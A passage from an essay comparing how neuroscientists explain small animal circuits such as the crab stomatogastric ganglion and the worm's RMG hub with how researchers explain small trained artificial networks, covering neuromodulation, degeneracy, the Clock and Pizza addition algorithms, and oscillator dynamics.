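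A modulator's effect on the whole circuit can depend on a neuron that does not respond to it. In the spiny lobster, proctolin never drove the pyloric rhythm faster than about one cycle per second, although the rhythm can go faster under other conditions. Proctolin made the main pacemaker neuron cycle two or three times a second when it was isolated, but had no effect on isolated pyloric dilator neurons. Physiologists killed the dilators one after the other in an otherwise intact circuit and found that these neurons had been slowing the pacemaker through gap junctions. Nobody could have worked this out from a list of the neurons that respond to proctolin.

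An experiment on the crab went further and turned the effect of one modulator into that of another. Proctolin and crustacean cardioactive peptide (CCAP) switch on the same current but produce different rhythms, apparently because they act on different sets of neurons. Two types of pyloric neuron respond to proctolin but not to CCAP. The experimenters applied CCAP to the ganglion and used a computer to inject the missing current into two of these neurons. The rhythm changed to the one that proctolin produces. This is a very good explanation by the standards of the rest of biology, because the experimenters used the mechanism to predict the result of an intervention and then carried out the intervention.

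Adding a substance to the dish does not always reproduce the effect of the neuron that releases it. The neuron MCN5 produces its own version of the gastric mill rhythm by releasing the peptide Gly¹-SIFamide along with glutamate. The glutamate inhibits the LP neuron, but the peptide alone excites it. *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* therefore imitated MCN5 by adding the peptide and silencing LP.

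Eve Marder, who has studied the STG for decades, concluded in *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits* (2012) that the connectome provides only "a minimal structure" and that modulators determine which working circuits operate within it. More than 30 substances modulate the crustacean STG. If each were either present or absent, there would be about a billion possible mixtures, although many may never occur in a living crab or may have similar effects.

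The table supports Marder's conclusion but also limits it. Without its usual modulators, the ganglion still kept a regular rhythm 39 per cent of the time, so the wiring and the neurons' own properties are sometimes enough to produce one. They can also adapt. *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness* found that the ganglion regains its rhythm by itself if it goes without modulators for long enough. An experimenter who removes a modulator and waits is therefore no longer studying quite the same circuit.

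### The worm's social circuit

Many wild strains of *C. elegans* gather in clumps where food is plentiful, while worms of the standard laboratory strain feed alone. *The FMRFamide-Like Peptide Family in Nematodes* traces the difference to a single amino acid in NPR-1, a neuropeptide receptor. The laboratory strain acquired an overactive version of the receptor early in its time in the laboratory, a change that an electron microscope would not reveal.

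NPR-1 affects behaviour largely through a neuron called RMG. RMG is a hub, connected by gap junctions to several types of sensory neuron that detect oxygen, pheromones and harmful chemicals. When NPR-1 is very active, RMG has little influence on behaviour, but the sensory neurons can still act through their chemical synapses with other cells. Rockefeller University's *Research defines neurons that control sociability in worms*, an account of the work that identified this circuit in 2009, describes NPR-1 as setting RMG's activity level.

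At that point, the evidence that the gap junctions mattered was mostly anatomical. Jang, Levy and colleagues (2017) tested whether they did in *Dissection of neuronal gap junction circuits that regulate social behavior*. They started with worms that lack a working NPR-1 and therefore clump, and disabled 21 of the worm's 25 predicted gap-junction genes, one at a time. Two of the genes, *unc-7* and *unc-9*, were especially important for clumping. Worms without them also move badly, which could by itself keep them apart, so the researchers deleted *unc-9* from only RMG and a few other cells. These worms clumped much less, and the results indicated that they could still move normally. Deleting the gene from the oxygen-sensing neuron URX did not have this effect.

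Laurent, Soltesz and colleagues (2015), in *Decoding a neural circuit controlling global animal state in C. elegans*, found that RMG still responds to oxygen in worms with NPR-1. Air is 21 per cent oxygen, a level that tells a worm it has strayed to the surface. In worms without NPR-1, URX responds to the oxygen and activates RMG, and the worm moves fast until the level falls. In the laboratory strain, which has NPR-1, RMG's calcium rose almost as much, but the worms hardly sped up. Stimulating RMG directly with light also had little effect on them, though it made worms without NPR-1 move fast even in 7 per cent oxygen. NPR-1 therefore seems to act mainly on what RMG releases rather than by silencing it, and recordings of RMG's calcium show little of the difference between the two kinds of worm.

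Killing the pheromone-sensing neuron ASK, one of the spokes, did not affect the response to oxygen, and neither did killing two other spokes, ASH and ADL, together. But a mutation in an ion channel that ASH and ADL use weakened the response considerably. Laurent and colleagues suspect that a living but underactive spoke drains current, or some other excitatory signal, from RMG through the gap junctions, which a dead neuron can't do. If they are right, altering a neuron can disrupt a circuit more than removing it, and ablation alone would have missed the neuron's influence.

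ADL shows how hard it is to predict behaviour from a wiring diagram. *Neuromodulatory State and Sex Specify Alternative Behaviors through Antagonistic Synaptic Pathways* (Jang, Kim and colleagues) reports that one pheromone repelled hermaphrodites of the laboratory strain, attracted the males and usually left hermaphrodites with reduced NPR-1 activity indifferent. ADL's chemical synapses promote avoidance, while its gap junctions with RMG favour the opposite. The wiring diagram includes both pathways but does not determine which one prevails.

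### A map of the peptide signals

The worm has about 150 known or likely peptide receptors, including NPR-1, and its genes encode more than 300 peptides. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues built their 2023 map from three kinds of data. They took 92 pairings that work at low concentrations from laboratory tests of which peptides activate which receptors. Gene-expression data showed which neurons make each peptide and each receptor. They used anatomical data to limit how far a peptide could travel. The map links one neuron to another if the first makes a peptide, the second has a matching receptor and the two are close enough.

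The map contains 34 per cent of all possible links if peptides reach only neurons whose fibres run in the same bundle, and 44 per cent if they can travel anywhere within the same region of the body, such as the head. Chemical synapses form 2.5 per cent of all possible links. The peptide network also has a much larger core of highly connected neurons, with 156, more than half the nervous system, compared with 11 in the synaptic network. Some pairs of neurons have many parallel links, up to 18 different combinations of peptide and receptor.

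Only about 5 per cent of the short-range peptide links run between neurons that also have a synapse. But those 1,522 pairs make up about two thirds of all pairs with a synapse, roughly twice as many as expected by chance.

Nobody has observed most of these possible links in action. A neuron may make a peptide without releasing it, or release too little to affect a distant receptor. The map could also be missing links, because Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues used strict thresholds and many receptors still have no known peptide. Still, the map casts doubt on the idea that the wiring predicts activity best in the pharynx because there is less extrasynaptic signalling there. On the peptide map, every type of pharyngeal neuron receives at least 90 per cent of its incoming links from outside the pharynx. Either few of those links were active during the recordings, or the pharynx is easier to predict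 for another reason.

### Two neurons and a change of gain

A neuron's gain is how steeply its output rises with its input, and many modulators change it. Two artificial neurons that inhibit each other are enough to show what that can do:

dx/dt = −x + tanh(−g·y)

dy/dt = −y + tanh(−g·x)

Here x and y are the neurons' activations, g is the gain, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The term −x makes x fall back to zero if nothing else acts on it. The S-shaped function tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and levels off at −1 and 1.

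Suppose a brief input pushes the pair to x = 0.4 and y = −0.4. With a gain of 0.5, y drives x towards tanh(0.2), which is about 0.2. That is less than 0.4, so x shrinks. The same happens to y with the signs reversed, and both neurons settle at zero.

With a gain of 2, y drives x towards tanh(0.8), or about 0.66. Now x grows and pushes y further down, which pushes x further up. The process stops when x is about 0.96 and y about −0.96, because tanh(2 × 0.96) is also about 0.96. If the first push had gone the other way, x would have ended at about −0.96 and y at about 0.96.

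The switch between the two kinds of behaviour comes at a gain of 1. Near zero, tanh hardly changes its input, so subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d(x − y)/dt = (g − 1)(x − y)

If the gain g is below 1, any difference between the neurons dies away and the pair loses all trace of a past input. The difference grows if g is above 1, which makes the pair a one-bit memory of which neuron came out ahead. A connectome would contain the same two inhibitory connections in both cases.

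### How a network with fixed weights can do the same

In these equations, the gain multiplies a connection, so changing it amounts to changing a weight. A trained network's weights are fixed, which might seem to rule out anything similar. But an ordinary input can have the same effect. Keep the gain at 2 and give both neurons an extra constant input c:

dx/dt = −x + tanh(−2y + c)

dy/dt = −y + tanh(−2x + c)

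When c is 0, the pair has its two stable states and works as a memory, but when c is 3, both neurons end at about 0.86 wherever they start, so the pair no longer works as a memory. The extra input has pushed them onto the flat upper part of the S-curve, where a change in input barely changes the output. The effective gain there is about 0.53, close to the low-gain case above.

Researchers who train one recurrent network on several tasks usually give it a cue like this, an extra input that indicates which task to do. The weights are the same for every task, but the cue can change which neurons respond strongly to the other inputs, and so which circuit is active.

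Networks whose neurons turn negative sums into zero can switch even more abruptly. If a cue adds a large negative number to a neuron's sum, the neuron outputs zero whatever its other inputs are, so it temporarily drops out of the circuit. Ordinary inputs can also switch the circuit without a separate cue. ARC's ten-weight network, one of the smallest anyone has explained, does its arithmetic differently in each of its six input regions, so it too has one wiring diagram and several circuits.

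Other designs have modulation built in. Many recurrent networks contain gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step and multiplies by other signals. In one common form,

new value = (1 − z) × old value + z × proposed value

where z is the gate. If the old value is 3 and the proposed value is 7, a gate of 0 keeps the 3, a gate of 1 replaces it with the 7, and a gate of 0.25 gives 4. A gate that stays near 0 makes a neuron hold its value for a long time, and one near 1 makes it follow its input.

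A transformer computes the strength of the connection between two positions in a text. It gives each earlier position a score and converts the scores into shares. Scores of 2 and 0 for two words become shares of 88 and 12 per cent. In another sentence the scores may be 0 and 2, which reverses the shares. The learned weights determine how the network computes the scores, but the pattern of connections is different for each text.

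One network can also set the weights of another. Suppose the first network outputs a number c between 0 and 1, and a connection in the second has the weight 2c − 1. The connection is excitatory when c is 1, because its weight is 1, and inhibitory when c is 0, because its weight is −1. The crab's paired synapses change from net inhibition to net excitation in a similar way, through chemical signals. Some researchers imitate neuromodulation more directly by using a small network to scale groups of connections in a recurrent network together, much as one peptide acts on many neurons.

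### When the modulator is in the recording

In all these designs, the modulator is a number that the network receives or computes, so a researcher can record and set it like any other activation. By contrast, a physiologist who blocks the nerve to a crab's STG removes an unknown mixture of substances that can differ between crabs.

The comparison with RMG favours artificial networks even more. RMG's calcium signals were nearly the same in two strains of worm, but its effect on behaviour was very different because NPR-1 acted on a step that the recording did not capture. An ordinary artificial neuron has no such step, so the same activation always makes the same direct contribution to the next neuron's sum. In a network with gates, a researcher also needs the gate's value, but the recording includes that too. And if she removes a cue, the weights do not slowly adjust to its absence, whereas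 the crab's ganglion seems to.

So artificial networks remove the problem of measuring modulation, because the researcher has all the numbers. But finding out which of those numbers modulate the circuit is harder than in the crab. Proctolin is a separate substance that a physiologist can buy and add to a dish. In an artificial network, nothing distinguishes a modulating activation from any other, and one neuron can carry information to some of its targets while setting the gain of others.

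Until she does, ordinary tests can mislead her. If she silences y in the pair of neurons with fixed weights while the cue is off, x falls from 0.96 to 0 and the memory disappears, so y looks essential. If she does it with the cue on, x only rises from 0.86 to 0.995, so y looks almost irrelevant. Both results are correct, but only for the condition she tested. Averaging over conditions can be worse. If a connection has a weight of 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, its average weight is 0, although it always acts at full strength.

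How much of this difficulty remains depends on how many conditions an explanation has to cover. A network with a cue for each of five tasks may need five explanations, or fewer if the tasks share parts. A network that switches neurons on and off according to its input can need far more. ARC's 432-weight network, for example, has far too many on-off patterns to explain one by one.

A good explanation can still cover many patterns, though. In that network, the pair of neurons that tracks the largest number so far uses one circuit when the latest number is a new maximum and another when it isn't. ARC's single explanation of the pair covers both circuits.

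## Degeneracy: different parameters, the same behaviour

ARC's explanation of the two neurons that track the largest number applies to one trained network. A second network of the same size, trained on the same task from different random weights, might do it differently. Similarly, two crabs can produce almost the same stomach rhythm with synapses and ion channels of quite different strengths.

Biologists call it degeneracy when different parts or parameter values produce the same function. Redundancy means having identical copies, such as two identical watches. A watch and a sundial are degenerate because they work differently but both tell the time during the day. They still differ in other conditions, since only the watch works at night. Listing a network's neurons in a different order changes the table of weights but not how the network works. Mathematicians call this kind of change a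 symmetry, and it doesn't count as degeneracy.

### Twenty million model circuits

Marder writes in *Variability, Homeostasis per Contents and Compensation in Rhythmic Motor Networks* that most experimental neuroscientists of the 1980s would have guessed that an animal has to set each synapse to within about 5 per cent of the right strength. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, tested that idea on a computer model of the lobster's pyloric rhythm. They reduced the circuit to three model neurons connected by seven inhibitory synapses. One neuron stood for the whole pacemaker group, one for LP, and one for the PY neurons, which fire last in each cycle.

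They then simulated every combination of a range of settings. Each synapse had one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving neuron's voltage down, which makes 135,000 combinations. The pacemaker and LP each had five versions and PY had six, with different mixtures of ion channels, which makes 150 combinations of neurons. Together these give 20,250,000 circuits, which took several months to simulate and sort.

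The neurons fired in the right order in 4,047,375 of these circuits, or 20 per cent. For a stricter test, Prinz and colleagues used recordings from 99 lobsters to find the normal range of 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of a cycle and the delay between two neurons' bursts. All 15 features fell within the lobsters' range in 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total.

The successful circuits had little else in common. All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses ranged over every strength tested, including zero. The seventh, from LP to PY, exceeded 3 per cent of the strongest setting in only 0.1 per cent of the successful circuits, and it is weak in real animals too. Prinz and colleagues also picked out 633 circuits whose rhythms were within 10 per cent of one another's on every feature, or nearly so. Even among these, most of the synapses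 varied over their full range.

About 98 per cent of the combinations failed the stricter test, so an animal can't have just any settings. A strong synapse in one place requires suitable values elsewhere. But you can't tell much about whether a circuit will work from the strength of any single synapse, except perhaps LP to PY.

Much simpler networks are also degenerate, so degeneracy does not depend on the details of ion channels. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, an evolutionary search produced small recurrent networks of artificial neurons that generate the pyloric rhythm. Their rhythms had the same order and similar timing, but 7 of the networks' 15 parameters spanned more than 94 per cent of their allowed range.

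However, a collection of models can only show which circuits would work, not which ones lobsters have. For this reason, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned the conclusion that real circuits vary this much in *Models wagging the dog*. Each model also had to work in only one chemical state, and Prinz and colleagues acknowledged that fewer circuits might qualify if each had to respond properly to neuromodulators as well.

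### Differences between real animals

Measurements in crabs and lobsters have since supported the idea that the variation is real. The abstract of a talk at the University of Oxford reports two- to six-fold differences between animals in the strength of the same synapse, the density of ion channels and the number of RNA copies that cells use to make those channels. Marder describes one comparison in which the LP neurons of different crabs had almost identical activity, but one of their potassium currents varied two- to four-fold across eight or nine animals. Physiologists had long blamed ranges like this on experimental error. Some of the spread probably is error, but the RNA counts are measured differently and vary about as much.

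Neurons last for an animal's whole life but constantly replace their ion channels, which last a couple of weeks at most. Marder thinks feedback in the cell adjusts the new channels to keep the neuron's activity close to a target, which would allow each animal to arrive at its own mixture of channels.

A current can differ four-fold between two healthy crabs, yet a neuromodulator that changes it by only 30 per cent can still have an effect. Marder's explanation is that each crab's other currents compensate for its own value of that current, and a sudden 30 per cent change upsets the balance. The size of the effect therefore depends on the crab.

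Ganglia that behave alike under normal conditions can respond quite differently to stress. In *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*, Tang and colleagues (2012) warmed ganglia from crabs. The relative timing of the pyloric neurons barely changed between 7 and 23 °C. Above 23 °C, the timing varied more from animal to animal, and at still higher temperatures the rhythm broke down, though it recovered afterwards. Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018) found a similar pattern with acidity. The rhythm generally survived from pH 6.1 to 8.8, but animals varied greatly in how sensitive they were.

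*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested 100 model circuits that produce similar rhythms with different parameters. The circuits tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to the neurons' own channels. This is a problem for explaining a rhythm from a connectome, which records synapses but not channels.

The wiring can differ too, at least between species. The sea slugs *Melibe leonina* and *Dendronotus iris* both swim by bending from side to side, using corresponding neurons that are connected differently. In 2017, Akira Sakurai and Paul Katz used a drug to block synapses in *Dendronotus*, which stopped the swimming rhythm. When they used a computer to create artificial synapses arranged as in *Melibe*, the rhythm returned. The *Dendronotus* neurons could therefore produce the rhythm with either species' wiring, and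 a biologist who worked out one slug's circuit would be wrong to assume that the other's was the same.

Degeneracy also makes it hard to tell how a single circuit changes from one state to another. Gutierrez, O'Leary and Marder (2013) modelled five neurons: a pair with a fast rhythm, a pair with a slow rhythm, and a hub neuron connected to both. The hub could join either rhythm, and changing the strength of the gap junctions or of either of two sets of inhibitory synapses could switch it from one to the other. A physiologist who saw only the hub's switch could not tell which of the three changes had caused it.

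### Why an average can fail

A neuron model built from averages can be wrong even if every measurement is perfect, as Golowasch and colleagues showed in 2002 in *Failure of averaging in the construction of a conductance-based neuron model*. A physiologist can usually measure only a few properties of a neuron before the experiment ends, so the obvious way to build a complete model is to measure different properties in different animals and use the averages. Golowasch and colleagues varied five currents at random in a model neuron and kept the versions that fired a single spike in each burst. A model neuron with the average currents of this group fired three spikes per burst.

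A network with two weights has the same problem. Suppose its output should equal its input x, and it computes

y = a · b · x

The network works whenever a times b is 1:

| a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | x |
| 0.25 | 4 | x |
| 2.125 (average) | 2.125 (average) | about 4.5x |

The first two networks are both perfect, but a network with the average of their parameters is wrong by a factor of 4.5. This is because the pairs of parameter values that work lie on a curve, and the midpoint between two points on a curve is usually not on it.

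The successful settings can form one connected region even though averaging them fails. Before building her circuits, Prinz had simulated about 1.7 million versions of a single neuron. According to Marder, 99.96 per cent of the versions that fired steadily were connected by small steps, each of which changed one current and kept the neuron firing steadily. A real neuron could therefore adjust its channels gradually and keep working. But the average of several working settings may lie outside the region.

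For the fly models discussed earlier, the unmeasured physiology may therefore differ from fly to fly. Filling each gap with an average from many flies could produce a model that resembles none of them.

### The same network in disguise

The two working networks in the table differ only by a symmetry. We can treat a as the weight into a neuron and b as the weight out of it. Multiplying a by 16 and dividing b by 16 turns the second network into the first. If we rescale both networks so that a is 1, b also becomes 1, and their average is (1, 1), which works perfectly. The same rescaling works for neurons that turn negative sums into zero, as long as the scaling factor is positive.

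Reordering the neurons is the other common symmetry. The 16 hidden neurons in ARC's 432-weight network can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, each giving a different table of weights for the same network. Before comparing two networks, a researcher can put their neurons in the best matching order and bring them to a common scale. Any difference this removes was only in how the networks were written down.

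Nobody can do the same for a crab, because a change in its potassium channels never exactly cancels a change in its calcium channels. The two types open at different voltages and speeds. The differences between animals are therefore real, and stress can reveal them. But artificial networks can also differ in real ways, including by using different algorithms for the same task.

### A second way to add on a clock face

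Nanda's team explained how a network can add on a clock face by turning numbers into angles and adding the angles. Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that closely related networks use another method. They called Nanda's method the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

The Pizza method also places the numbers around a dial, but it then finds the point halfway between them. On a 12-hour dial, these pairs all add up to 2:

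| Pair | Direction of the halfway point from the centre |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 o'clock |
| 12 and 2 | 1 o'clock |
| 5 and 9 | 7 o'clock |
| 6 and 8 | 7 o'clock |

All the halfway points lie on the straight line from 1 to 7 through the centre. Each of the 12 possible answers has its own line, so the network only has to determine which line the halfway point is on. Cutting the dial between the lines gives each answer a pair of opposite slices, which is where the name comes from.

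The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial. The point halfway between 4 and 10 is the centre, which is on every line. The point halfway between 3 and 9 is also the centre, although the two sums have different answers. Zhong and colleagues used a 59-hour clock, on which no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. Using several dials helps, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one dial usually aren't on another. One network got 91.4 per cent of sums right with three dials, and 32.8 per cent when the researchers cut it down to one.

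The two methods also need different arithmetic. The Clock has to multiply numbers that depend on the inputs, which a transformer can do through attention, the mechanism that sets how much each position draws on the others. The Pizza needs only absolute values, and two ordinary neurons can compute one:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Zhong and colleagues therefore expected networks with weak attention to favour the Pizza, and they did. As the researchers increased the attention, networks switched to the Clock at a fairly sharp point, which was at a higher level of attention in wider networks. When they isolated a dial in one network without adjustable attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. Many networks fitted neither description. Only about a third of the single-layer networks stored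 the numbers in clean circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later work.

Two more recent studies argue that the Clock and the Pizza are really the same. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare both to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. Either remainder alone would fit several numbers. In the trained networks, each dial similarly narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that are close together on that dial, and only the right answer is in every group. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in plain networks and in both kinds of transformer, with one to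 four layers. In most cases, they could replace the neurons with idealised waves without making the network less accurate.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then downloaded one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong's team had trained. In both, the inputs to a dial's neurons formed a flat disc, the shape the Pizza's halfway points make. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

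If they are right, the best-known explanation of a small network needs a correction. The network would still use the dials and the final cosine scores, but it would get from one to the other differently than Nanda's team thought. The two kinds of network still differ, though. Zhong and colleagues found that the score for the right answer depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers being added in their Pizza network, and much less in their Clock network. Whether these count as two algorithms or two versions of one depends on how detailed the description is. A more general description covers more networks but predicts less about each. For example, the remainder scheme doesn't predict which sums a particular network will do worst on.

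### Thousands of recurrent networks

*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reported that recurrent networks trained with identical settings also learned qualitatively different solutions to several tasks, even though their outputs were the same during training. The solutions fell into a handful of types, and a network's activity on familiar inputs gave some indication of which type it had learned.

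Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied what makes the variation larger or smaller. They trained 3,400 networks, usually with 128 neurons each, on four kinds of task: remembering the latest signal on each of several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing a wave of a given frequency, and keeping track of a position from speed and direction. For each version of a task, they trained 50 networks from different random weights until all had about the same error. They then measured how much the networks differed in three respects:

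- Behaviour: how much their errors varied on longer sequences than they had trained on, usually twice as long.
- Dynamics: how differently their activity changed over time. The researchers fitted a simple rule to each network that predicts its next state, then compared the rules after rotating them to match as closely as possible.
- Weights: how far apart their tables of recurrent weights were, after putting the neurons in the best matching order.

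Four factors affected the variation:

| Increase in | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the task | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Feature learning | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Size of the network | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Penalties that simplify the weights | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Feature learning is the extent to which training changes a network's internal signals from the random ones it started with. The penalties either push many weights to zero or reduce the number of independent patterns in the table of weights.

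A harder task leaves fewer ways to succeed, which would explain why the networks' dynamics become more alike. Their weights end up further apart, probably in part because training has to move them further from their random starting values. Anyone comparing only the weights would conclude that harder tasks make networks less alike, and would miss the greater similarity in their activity.

Two of the results for weights are less certain than they appear in the table. The neurons have an S-shaped response (tanh), so reversing the sign of everything that goes into and out of a neuron leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The measure corrects for the order of the neurons but not for this symmetry, so it may count two copies of one network as different. For networks of different sizes, Huang and colleagues also divided the distance by the number of weights. If every weight in two networks differed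 by 0.1, the result would fall to a quarter when the networks grew from 64 to 256 neurons. Larger networks could therefore appear to have more similar weights even if the typical difference were the same. Neither problem affects the results for dynamics and behaviour.

In a plain-language account of the study, Huang and Rajan (2026) advise researchers who want a common mechanism to use larger networks, harder tasks or penalties. Those who want to model differences between individuals can use smaller networks. Small networks trained on easy tasks ought to be the easiest to explain, but their activity varies the most from one training run to the next.

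Even when many networks solve a task in the same way, the reason may be the training method and not the task. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method for finding solutions that ordinary training misses. The method trains networks one after another and penalises each for activity that is predictable from that of the earlier ones. On classic neuroscience tasks, ordinary networks often hold information in fixed points, which are states that a network stays in once it reaches them. The unusual networks found by this method instead held the information in activity that kept changing, and they sometimes did better under difficult conditions that they had not been trained on.

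Some features recur across training runs. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found that networks trained to produce the same rhythms had different internal structures, but one group of neurons stayed relatively independent in most runs. The paper recommends checking many runs before treating any feature as part of the mechanism.

### Several explanations of one network

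So far the variation has been between networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a single network can have several valid explanations. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR. The answer to XOR is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, as with a stairwell light that has two switches. Logic gates can compute it in more than one way:

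(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

(A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A)

Méloux and colleagues first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. They then looked for ways to describe each part's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 descriptions per part, or about 45,500 in all. They also started with just two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network whose activations matched an algorithm's steps. They counted a match only if changing the activations changed the output as the algorithm predicted. This gave 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

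One neuron can have two descriptions. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are true. The neuron is an OR gate if we count any activation above 0 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only 2 as "on". The neurons that follow rule out some descriptions, but in these networks many remained.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. But no network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2 per cent did by the second.

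These numbers partly reflect how easy the tests are to pass. A part of the network that can compute XOR on its own may not be what produces the answer when the whole network is running. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and justify leaving any part out. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, since that would mean rejecting a completely different explanation because it has one extra neuron.

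They also ask whether having several explanations matters. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so. ARC's standard would also allow more than one way of getting a good estimate.

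### Explaining one network and explaining the next

Degeneracy may be a smaller problem for AI researchers than for biologists. A physiologist who measures a potassium current in one crab and a synapse in another can end up with a combination of values that no crab has. A researcher can read every weight of a single trained network, so she doesn't need to combine or average measurements from different networks. On this argument, degeneracy limits how far her explanation generalises to other networks, but does not stop her from explaining the one she is studying.

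ARC's work on its smallest network supports this. The explanation of those ten weights is correct even if every other network trained on the task works differently. The differences between trained networks can also be useful. Prinz and colleagues could see that the synapse from LP to PY was important because it stayed weak while the others varied. Researchers can look for such constants by training a thousand networks, which is easier than studying a thousand crabs.

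Degeneracy can also exist within a single network. In the Pizza networks, several dials do the same job with different weaknesses, so removing one may reveal little about what it contributes. One of those networks also had three extra dials that were clearly visible in its parameters but had little effect on its answers, and someone who found them first could easily have mistaken them for the mechanism.

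The disagreement over the Clock also concerns individual networks. Zhong's team and Moisescu-Pareja's examined the same files, with every weight available, and described them differently two and a half years apart. The teams agree on what numbers the networks compute but disagree about which features of the calculation belong in the explanation. More measurements of the same weights may not settle that.

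## Dynamics: activity that feeds back on itself

A network that does clock-face addition passes its numbers from input to output and stops. In the crab's stomach circuit, activity keeps going because each neuron affects others that soon affect it in return. What a neuron does now therefore depends on what the whole circuit did a moment ago.

A neural network whose activity feeds back on itself is a dynamical system, which means it has a state and a rule for how that state changes. The network's state is the list of all its neurons' activity levels. The state of a pendulum clock is roughly the pendulum's angle and speed. If someone nudges the swinging pendulum, it soon returns to its usual swing. That swing is an attractor, a state or repeating cycle that the system returns to after a small disturbance. Hanging still is another attractor. As the clock's spring winds down, the push on the pendulum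 weakens, and below a certain strength the swing dies out. That threshold is a bifurcation, a point where a small change in a parameter, here the strength of the push, changes the kind of behaviour.

Marder and Bucher (2001) explain in *Central pattern generators and the control of rhythmic movements* that a rhythm can come from a single part of a circuit or from the loop as a whole. The pyloric rhythm comes from a single part, its pacemaker neurons, which can fire in bursts on their own. In other circuits, no neuron is rhythmic by itself, so a physiologist who tested each neuron in isolation would not find the rhythm.

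### Two neurons that take turns

The simplest circuit of this kind is the half-centre oscillator, two neurons or groups of neurons that inhibit each other and fire in turn. The idea comes from Thomas Graham Brown, whose work Calabrese and Marder (2026) recount in *Blue plaque review series*. In 1911 he reported that a cat's leg muscles could still contract alternately, as in stepping, after he had cut the nerves that carry sensation from the legs. He proposed that two "half-centres" in the spinal cord inhibit each other, but realised that they would not necessarily oscillate, because one could keep the other silent.

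Suppose neurons A and B both receive a constant drive of 10, and each inhibits the other with twice its own output:

A = max(0, 10 − A's fatigue − 2B)

B = max(0, 10 − B's fatigue − 2A)

The outputs adjust almost at once, but fatigue changes slowly. It rises by 1 at each step while a neuron fires and falls by 1 while it is silent, until it reaches zero. The table starts just after A has taken over from B:

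| Step | A's fatigue | A's output | B's fatigue | B's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 | −16 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | −10 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

B stays silent while its sum is negative. At step 6 the sum reaches 2 and B begins to fire. Its output of 2 inhibits A by 4, which cancels A's remaining activity, so A falls silent and B jumps to 10. Six steps later they swap roles again.

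Without fatigue, A stays at 10 and B's sum stays at −10. Whichever neuron started ahead remains ahead, so the circuit is a one-bit memory, like the pair of high-gain neurons in the discussion of neuromodulation. It remains a memory if fatigue can't rise above 4, because A still fires at 6 and B's sum never gets past −2. The rhythm appears only when fatigue can exceed 5. This change from memory to rhythm is a bifurcation, and it happens without any change to the wiring diagram.

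The switch from one neuron to the other can come from fatigue in the active neuron or from a change in the silent one. In many neurons, inhibition slowly opens channels that let positive ions in, and this current pushes the neuron back towards firing. Suppose A never fatigues, but each step of inhibition adds 2 to B's sum. After six steps the sum is 10 + 12 − 20 = 2, and B starts firing although A is still at full strength. Physiologists call this escape, and they use the term release when the silent neuron starts firing because the active one has weakened.

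### Telling the two mechanisms apart

In *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation*, Morozova, Newstein and Marder (2022) built half-centres out of real neurons. They blocked the natural inputs to pairs of gastric mill neurons from the crab's STG, which left the neurons silent. A computer then measured each neuron's voltage and injected the currents that an inhibitory synapse, and the channels that inhibition opens, would have produced. The two neurons began to fire in alternating bursts.

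The computer also set the voltage at which a neuron started to inhibit its partner. When this threshold was between about −54 and −50 millivolts, the circuits worked by escape, and when it was between −38 and −30, they worked by release. For some settings of the two currents, the cycle frequency and most other features of the rhythm did not differ significantly between the mechanisms. Morozova and her colleagues concluded that the mechanism is practically impossible to identify from the undisturbed spikes alone.

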